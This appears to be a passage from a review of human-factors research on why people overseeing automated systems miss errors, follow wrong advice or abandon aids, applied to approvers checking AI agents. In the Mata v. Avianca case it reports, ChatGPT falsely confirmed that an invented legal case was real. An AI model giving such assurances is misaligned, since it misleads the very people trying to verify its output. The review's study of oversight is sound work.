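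*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability, and it got worse as reliability rose and as people gained experience with the system. People also missed more failures when displays took more thought to read. The dissertation behind this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), adds that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often monitored less well overall.

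These results are hard to reconcile with the similar performance of the two constant-reliability groups. The range of reliability tested probably explains the discrepancy, because 56% and 87.5% are both poor by aircraft standards, and people at either level saw the automation fail every few minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues limited their finding to the range they had tested.

Single-failure experiments are closer to real products but much less precise, because each participant contributes only one hit or miss. If 20 people out of 40 notice the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A person's response to the first failure may also be a poor guide to how they will watch in the hour after it. Prinzel recounts a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which an aid for air traffic control failed twice in two hours. People with the aid were slower to respond to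 the first failure but faster to respond to the second.

### Why people miss failures

Other work can draw attention away from the automated task. The 1993 control condition is the clearest evidence, because the problem disappeared when the other tasks were removed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a famous real case, the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were absorbed in a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

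People also get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, even with nothing else to do. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement* and have found it repeatedly since Mackworth's work in the 1940s. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Part of the problem is that the mind wanders. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when they did not have to interact with the system, they thought more often about unrelated things rather than using the free time to plan the rest of the flight.

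People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments have found this *low-prevalence effect* with driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets even when a tenth of images contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

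The higher miss rate at low prevalence has to be weighed against the smaller number of targets. In 1,000 images, Wolfe's participants would have missed 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and three of ten at 1%. The miss rate roughly quadrupled, but the number of misses fell by more than 90%.

Researchers disagree about whether the low-prevalence effect occurs because people who seldom find a target give up each search sooner, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) study the second explanation, a shift in the *criterion*, in their meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses, and the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also produced more false alarms, which would be expected if people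 had only become more willing to report a target. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the idea that people give up too soon. If so, making people search for longer may do little to help those who watch a live feed.

Rarity and declining vigilance may be partly the same explanation for missed targets, with mind wandering as the link. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

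All these searches are visual, and the person usually knows what the target looks like. Someone checking payments for approval has to recognize a mistake that may take any form, and may need to read a policy to do so. Rarity probably matters there too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Whoever runs a human check can find out which explanation applies by changing one thing at a time:

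| Possible cause | What to change or compare | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other work draws attention away | Remove the other work for a while, with the same error rate | The catch rate rises at once |
| Vigilance declines | Compare similar errors early and late in a shift, with the same workload | People miss more of the late ones |
| Errors are too rare | Compare streams of work with different error rates, for equal time and workload | People catch a larger share where errors are common, perhaps with more false alarms |

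A log of what the overseer opened can also help show why they missed an error. If a payment approver never opened the wrong payment, the likely causes are competing work or a decision not to look. If they opened and approved it, they may have searched too briefly or lacked the knowledge to see the problem.

By these tests, competition for attention explains most of the results of the gauge experiments. Time alone cannot account for the gap between the constant and alternating groups, since both spent equally long at the task. Rarity cannot account for it either, since people with two failures to catch did about as well as people with seven. But Langer's idea, or something like it, still seems necessary to explain why alternating reliability helped. The causes are harder to separate in Bailey and Scerbo's studies, because people had another task, the failures were very rare, and people gained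 experience with the system from session to session.

### Noticing that a product has become worse

A product can also deteriorate gradually, for example when the agent starts receiving a new kind of claim that it handles badly. The overseer can't detect the change from any single output and has to infer it from a slight rise in errors.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Their 60 participants inspected phone screens for scratches using an automated aid. The aid was initially 75% or 90% reliable, and participants had at least 60 trials to get used to it. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, with no warning. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and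 pressed a button if they thought the aid had become worse.

After 100 trials, it took a fall of about 2.5 points for half of them to have pressed the button if the aid had started at 75%, and about 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues think that people who are used to a reliable aid tend to dismiss its first extra errors as chance. That is plausible, but their fitted curves also show how often a typical participant would press the button when nothing had changed:

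| Fall in reliability | Chance of a report after 100 trials, aid started at 75% | Chance of a report after 100 trials, aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the 75% aid needed a smaller decline largely because they were more willing to report one, and they would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. People with the 90% aid were better at telling whether a decline was real. This is unsurprising because a fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth. Starting with a reliable product therefore made people slow to report a small decline, but they could still detect declines.

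Real overseers will do worse than Tan's participants, who knew that the aid might deteriorate and checked everything it produced. An approver who sees 200 claims a day, with an error rate of 5%, and catches one error in five will notice about two errors a day. If the error rate doubles, they will notice about four. But even at the original rate, they would notice four or more about one day in seven by chance, so they have little reason to suspect a change for a while. This is another reason to keep auditing a random sample.

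### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

In 2000, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a miss alone does not show complacency, and that a person's rate of checking should be compared with an optimal rate. Someone watching several things can look at each only occasionally, so a failure may begin and end between two looks even if they check at sensible intervals.

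Each fault in the gauge task lasted ten seconds. If one glance is enough to see a fault, someone who glances every ten seconds will catch them all, and someone who glances every 30 seconds will catch about a third. Catching every failure therefore takes 60 glances in ten minutes. That is 30 glances per failure with the 87.5% automation, but only about nine with the 56.25% automation. Every glance takes attention from the joystick and the fuel, which the researchers had told people to concentrate on. By the earlier reasoning about what a check is worth, people with the more reliable automation had less reason to look.

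*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation. In its model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, a result that must depend on the penalties assigned to checking the automation and to missing a failure. Earlier data, analyzed with the model, give mixed evidence of complacency. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make monitoring worse as trust builds.

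The comparison between constant and alternating automation holds up fairly well against the objection. People with constant 56.25% automation had more reason to watch, with seven failures to catch in each block against the alternating group's average of 4.5, yet they caught a smaller share. The alternating group did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so monitoring better apparently did little harm to their other work. It therefore seems unlikely that the constant groups' behaviour was also optimal. The constant groups still lagged in the last 20 minutes, when all sixteen malfunctions in each block needed a person, which supports the same conclusion. However, the researchers recorded key presses, so they could not tell whether people had looked too seldom or had looked without noticing the failures.

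Single-failure experiments are weaker evidence of complacency. An observer who expects almost no failures should look rarely, and one missed event is very little evidence of how often a person looked. Eye-tracking measures looking more directly. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which people looked at the underlying information less when automation was handling a task than when they did it themselves. But people automate tasks largely so that they can look less, so even these studies can show complacency only by comparing how often people looked with an optimal rate.

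A wrong payment does the same damage whether the approver was complacent or sensibly busy with something else, so the distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to release a product. It does matter when choosing a remedy. If people are already dividing their attention well, telling them to concentrate won't help. The company would do better to take away some of their other work, or to hold each payment for an hour so that an occasional check can still catch a wrong one.

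### Conditions that predict poor watching

Competing work is the best-supported predictor of when people stop watching. Adding or removing it changed the results in laboratory experiments. Prinzel notes that complacency is also associated with pilots having many functions to perform in reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where crews describe their own incidents. An approver who has to settle difficult claims while monitoring a stream of payments is in the same position.

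The next predictors are long stretches without a failure and long experience of the system. Bailey and Scerbo's evidence for both comes from simulators, and the support from real flights is weaker. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of the NASA reports in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable lapse of vigilance. Those reports cover only occasions when something went wrong, so they cannot show how often crews in the same conditions monitored the automation well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not cure it. Having the person temporarily take back the task may help more, since *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that shifting work between person and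 machine improved monitoring.

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, both in the laboratory and in the field, but only laboratory studies have isolated rarity as the cause. Radiologists miss up to 30% of targets and baggage screeners up to 95%, in work where as few as three cases in 1,000 contain a target. Rarity may not explain all of these misses, because some of the targets would be hard to see even if they were common.

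The evidence on constant reliability, complicated displays and gradual decline comes only from laboratories. The evidence on constant reliability is probably the least useful for predicting how people will watch AI agents. An agent does not fail twice in every ten minutes, and its errors may come in clusters, with long periods without any in between. This irregularity might keep an approver alert, as it did in the simulator, but the people in that experiment never went more than a few minutes without a failure to catch. To an approver who sees nothing wrong for three weeks, the agent's reliability seems perfectly constant.

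## Predicting when people accept wrong advice

Even an approver who looks at every claim can show automation bias and follow the agent's recommendation to pay a claim they should refuse. In experiments on this bias, researchers knowingly give people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Researchers divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into *errors of commission*, when a person follows a wrong recommendation, and *errors of omission*, when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An approver who pays a claim that the agent wrongly approved makes an error of commission, and one who misses a fraud that the agent did not flag makes an error of omission.

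Skitka measured both errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on eight short flights, during which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

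Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The overall scores imply that unaided students responded correctly to practically all of the six events for which the aid gave wrong instructions. General doubt about the aid did not protect students, who guessed on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed them.

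These students met both kinds of failure several times, so they may have come to expect them. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, looked only at the first failure after a run of perfect advice. Their participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. When the aid failed, one group got a wrong diagnosis and another got none. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. People who got no diagnosis took longer and lost some accuracy, but many evidently worked out the problem for themselves. This difference makes sense because a wrong diagnosis, which looks just like a right one, is harder to notice than a missing one.

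Missing advice is easier to deal with only if people notice it is missing. In breast screening, a scan that the AI leaves unmarked looks like an all-clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also spent less time on those cases. A fraud agent that raises no flag is probably more like the unmarked scan than like the blank diagnosis in the process simulation, which is closer to an agent that stops and asks the approver to decide.

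Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when they are unsure. This would help with errors the aid makes when its confidence is low, but Rabanser and colleagues found in tests that agents' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

### Checking the evidence and agreeing anyway

People sometimes follow wrong advice even after checking it. For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to find and repair faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Three quarters of them then worked with an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. The researchers had warned these students to check each diagnosis, and on average the students looked up over 90% of the readings they needed to do so.

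Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than they did on ordinary faults, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people looked at the contradictory data without taking it in, and that others noticed the contradiction but discounted it.

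In earlier experiments by the same group, by contrast, between 21% and 75% of people followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those had not checked everything they needed to. So the proportions of careless and unsuccessful checks seem to vary considerably between settings. A company that logs its approvers' work may therefore learn more from how long they keep the policy open than from whether they open it, particularly if they never slow down.

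A second person may not help much either. In another experiment by Skitka, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Telling students that they had to verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about errors of commission and omission reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not reduce omissions.

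### A model in which better advice leads to worse decisions

Checking takes effort, so people may sensibly accept some wrong advice. Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, and in the model a more accurate machine can make the final decisions less accurate.

A recruiter has to decide whether to interview a candidate, who is either good or weak. A machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The scores have probability density *as*ᵃ⁻¹ among good candidates and *a*(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ among weak ones, where *a* is the machine's precision. If *a* is 1, good and weak candidates are equally likely to get any given score, so the scores are useless. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores move toward 1 and weak candidates' toward 0.

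The recruiter uses the score to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. If half of all candidates are good, the odds that this one is good are (*s*/(1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹. The recruiter can then go with the more likely answer or investigate. An investigation always finds the truth but costs *C*, a fraction of the value of a correct decision, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong without it is greater than *C*. When *C* is 0.1, the recruiter investigates if the candidate's chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise relies on the score.

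A more precise machine leaves fewer candidates in that doubtful range. The recruiter investigates less, and makes some mistakes about the candidates they did not investigate. With half of candidates good and *C* at 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Accuracy of the machine alone | Share of candidates the recruiter investigates | Wrong decisions per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
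| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 |
| 95% | 16% | 9 |
| 99% | 3% | 2 |

When the machine improves from 75% to 85%, the recruiter makes six more errors but is still better off because the effort saved outweighs them, though the employer may well disagree.

Distrust improves accuracy in this model. A recruiter who believes the 85%-accurate machine is only 75% accurate investigates about 75% of candidates instead of 49%, and makes two mistakes per 1,000 instead of 16. The extra investigations take effort but can never turn a right decision into a wrong one.

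Both results assume that effort guarantees a correct answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and expects the basic tension to remain without it. But the size of the effect changes a great deal when the assumption is dropped. In the experiment that tested the model, recruiters working without AI were right about 72% of the time. Suppose that investigating a case replaces the machine's score with a judgement of that quality, for the same effort. Investigating is then worthwhile only when the score leaves the recruiter less than 62% sure. Under these conditions, replacing a machine that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time raises the accuracy of the final decisions from about 79% to about 87%. Better advice can still reduce accuracy, but only by about a percentage point, and only with machines that are correct about 60% of the time.

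### What the recruiters did

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and had each review 44 applications for a software job. They had to pick out the applicants who were good enough at maths. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

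Some recruiters had no AI. The others got recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and the instructions told them which. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results come from the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Here each group's figure is the average without AI plus the estimated effect of the advice:

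| Advice | Correct decisions | Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The accuracy score also takes into account how confident the recruiter was, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.

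Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The difference in the accuracy score is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52), as could the difference in clicks. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is true only of the time people spent. It also notes that Dell'Acqua does not advise companies simply to use worse AI.

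The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" does not fit these results very well. The 85% algorithm would have got about 85% of applications right on its own, but recruiters who used it got 74% right. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Most of their mistakes must have come from overruling good advice. This is even clearer with the almost perfect algorithm, whose users rejected its recommendation about 15% of the time and were nearly always wrong to do so. Distrust did not help these recruiters, because their own judgement was worse than the advice.

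It is harder to tell how the 75% group used its advice. These recruiters followed it only 53% of the time. A recruiter who ignored the advice and was right 72% of the time would agree with it in about 61% of cases if the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the algorithm's. Either these recruiters reacted against the advice or the measure does not record simple agreement. Dell'Acqua also attributes the benefit of the weaker algorithm mainly to experienced recruiters, but the estimate for inexperienced recruiters is too imprecise to establish that they benefited less.

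If a company tells its approvers that a new agent is more accurate, they will probably spend less time on each claim. Whether more errors get through depends on how good the approvers already were at finding them.

### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

Radiologists are good at their task without help, so they have more to lose from bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the details. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms that they rated correctly was:

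| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The gaps somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of each gap presumably comes from correct suggestions helping people. Radiologists might also behave differently with a real product and real patients.

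*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI, which isolates the harm better. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and in some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false mark. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 of these readings in each condition, so the lack of any change among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

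The pattern extends beyond radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably measured as odds), while wrong support made people less accurate than they were without AI. According to the paper, people also defer more when a recommendation is harder to verify. This is a problem for long tasks, where checking the agent's answer can take nearly as much work as producing it.

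Researchers have begun similar experiments with language models, and what these can show depends on the comparison they use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who receive some erroneous recommendations with doctors who receive only correct ones. Like the mammography figures, the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts a trainee in breast imaging as biased whenever their answer matches the model's wrong suggestion. Some trainees would have made the same mistake alone, so the count needs to be compared with how often an unaided group makes it.

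A stricter test counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites a review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. That is far less than the drop among mammography readers, probably in part because people who have already made up their minds are harder to mislead.

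### Errors that people could not have caught alone

Following wrong advice sometimes does very little harm, because the person would have been wrong anyway. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions from tasks that ranged from reading long texts to spotting a deceptive AI. On the questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, people worked either alone or with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

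On the 46 test questions that the model got right, seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. People adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. That seems only partly right, because wrong advice did not lower average accuracy. People working alone got four fifths of those questions wrong, so on most of them an overseer who resisted the model would have made a different mistake. However, on some tedious questions and some matters of taste, such as which caption is funniest, most people were right alone and wrong with the suggestions. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The participants were not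 experts, who might have caught more errors.

Overall, people had few errors to catch, because the model was wrong and the majority of unaided people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect method of choosing between the model's answer and the majority's could therefore have added no more than about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. The best method the researchers tried, which used the confidence of both the model and the people, added 0.4 points.

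*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group did tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. On tasks that suited the model, those who used it got through about 12% more work and were about 25% faster. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model would tend to get wrong. Most consultants without AI solved it, but those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

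The "jagged frontier" of the title is the idea that AI can do one task well and another badly even though the two look equally difficult to a person. This describes well how an overseer experiences the reliability limit, because a consultant who has just had excellent help on one task has no obvious reason to distrust the help on the next. The researchers chose the problem because the model failed on it, so the 19 points show what can happen just beyond the limit, not how often it happens.

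Court filings that cite invented cases are the best-known errors of this kind outside the laboratory. Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited six made-up cases in a New York court in 2023. One of the lawyers doubted a case and asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Lawyers in many countries have since made the same kind of mistake, despite the publicity.

These filings prove that trained professionals sometimes accept wrong output that they could easily have checked, even when their reputation is at stake. But they don't show how often this happens, or what share of invented citations lawyers miss. A case becomes public when a judge or an opponent notices the invented citation. Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings with correct citations, the invented citations that lawyers removed before filing, or the ones that nobody noticed.

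### Whether the advice is still worth having

People often do better on average with advice that sometimes misleads them. In the NASA experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right among the 88 where it worked, and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed.

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. If correct advice raises a person's accuracy by *g* points, and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, people are better off with it when

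*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*),

where *p* is the error rate of the advice. For Skitka's students, *g* was about 13 points and *l* about 52, so the aid would have stopped helping at an error rate of roughly 20%. In the life-support simulation, correct diagnoses raised accuracy from about 91% to nearly 100%, and the wrong one lowered it from 93% to 57%. That also puts the break-even rate at about 20%, though the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Both estimates assume that people would treat less reliable advice in the same way, when in fact they would probably trust it less.

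Advice has to be more accurate to help people who are good at a task. An agent can raise the accuracy of an approver who gets 97% of claims right alone by at most three percentage points. If wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 40 points, the agent makes their decisions worse on average once it is wrong on more than 7% of claims. The threshold is lower still if the errors the agent introduces do more harm than the ones it prevents.

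Trials with doctors show that good advice doesn't always help, either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained little of its advantage. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a 2026 trial with kidney specialists, describes the earlier evidence on whether such models improve doctors' accuracy as limited and mixed.

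These results all compare people who have advice with people who don't. They can justify giving a doctor an AI assistant, but not relying on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. That requires comparing people who use the AI with the AI working alone. The NASA aid alone would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and students using it averaged 88.7. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but got five events wrong that it had got right, so their checking added almost nothing to its accuracy.

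The students in the life-support simulation did much better, catching 57% of the wrong diagnoses and rejecting hardly any of the right ones. They had trained for hours, could look up the evidence for every diagnosis, and had to plan a repair rather than deal with a gauge that would reset itself in ten seconds. An approver who handles 200 claims a day has about two and a half minutes for each, which may be enough to read a summary but not to check it against the policy.

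## Predicting when people stop using the product

An approver who keeps finding mistakes in the agent's summaries, or has no time to check them properly, may go back to settling claims by hand. This is disuse if relying on the agent would have given better results. Disuse is easy to overlook because a claim settled by hand looks like ordinary work.

A company can face both disuse and complacency with the same product. Stephanie Drzakowski, who offered 253 students an automatic screener in a simulated airport baggage search, treats using automation and monitoring it as separate decisions, so people can get either one wrong. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Riley in which students could let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, yet use did not drop after the system failed.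 When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

Luck alone can divide a team in this way. If an agent is 95% reliable, about a third of approvers will see no errors in their first 20 claims, while about 26% will see two or more and may conclude that the agent is wrong at least a tenth of the time. One person can also go from complacency to disuse. An approver who has stopped opening policies may learn about several weeks of bad payments from a single audit, decide that the agent has suddenly become worse, and stop using it.

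### What people do after seeing an error

Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation increased trust, which is useful only if the aid is reliable.

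In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested more directly whether people give up on an algorithm too easily. In the first of five studies, 361 people used business students' original applications to predict how well the students had done compared with their classmates. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results, some saw a statistical model's predictions and the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The model would have earned them an average of $1.78, and their own predictions $1.38.

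People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if it had predicted better than they had. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among people with no experience of it and 2.5 among those who had seen only its predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions started at 2.7 and did not fall significantly when they saw their own, larger mistakes. The pattern held in a study in which 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked for air travel and made errors almost twice as large as the model's.

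The model missed by about 23 percentile places on average, so anyone who had expected better was right to lose some confidence in it. The mistake was to bet instead on a human forecaster who missed by about 27.

The same studies also found *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. People were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves. Many of the pilots and radiologists in earlier experiments followed wrong advice, which also gives little reason to think that people generally dislike machines. A company should therefore expect plenty of early use, then a drop after the first obvious errors, particularly among people who think they can do the job themselves.

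Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after every practice prediction, which approvers seldom do. Because errors don't put people off unless they notice them, people could abandon an agent whose mistakes are obvious but trust another with the same error rate whose mistakes are hard to see.

Failures on easy tasks reduce trust more than failures on difficult ones, according to research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). An agent that adds two receipts incorrectly may lose an approver's confidence even if it reads policies better than the approver does.

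The timing of errors probably matters too, though Sanchez (2006), in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, observed that researchers had concentrated on the error rate and almost ignored timing. An approver can easily dismiss an error on the 300th claim, but an error on the third is a third of their experience of the agent. Prior expectations also affect how people react. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who expected high reliability reacted more strongly when it changed. In another, researchers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable when it was always 75% reliable. Even those told the correct figure later underestimated it, so publishing an agent's error rate will not necessarily make people's trust accurate.

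### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose that 1% of claims are fraudulent, and that the fraud agent flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50. It handles 95% of claims correctly, but about 85% of its flags are false. The share of alarms that are true is called the *positive predictive value*:

true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms).

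The share of alarms that are true falls when the problem becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same. In the *cry-wolf effect*, people get so many false alarms that they learn to ignore the true ones too.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm flagged containers as faulty in a simulated chemical plant. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, and the students knew roughly how many. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, while none of the 21 students for whom at least 70% were true ignored that many.

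Ignoring most alarms was often sensible in this experiment because the students could not check them, and responding to a false alarm was penalized as much as missing a fault. If only a tenth of the alarms were true, someone who ignored them all would be right 90% of the time. In a second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm in about eight seconds. Even those with the least reliable alarm checked most of its warnings, and none ignored nearly all of them. The cry-wolf effect stayed small when a check took 14 seconds, but extra work on other tasks affected how people responded. Checking also reduced the students' other work. Those with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 arithmetic tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

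Missed warnings, by contrast, make people doubt the system when it is silent. When the share of silences that were correct dropped from 98% to 93%, students in the second experiment checked many more of the containers the alarm had passed. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people act on alarms more readily when more of them are true, and trust silence more when it is more often correct. Misses seemed to affect checking more than false alarms did, though the difference could be due to chance. In some studies, false alarms also reduced trust in silence, so the two effects may not be entirely separate.

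An insurer can therefore expect approvers to click past a fraud agent's alerts if it flags too many claims. If the agent misses frauds that are discovered later, approvers may start investigating every claim themselves, which removes most of the reason for having the agent.

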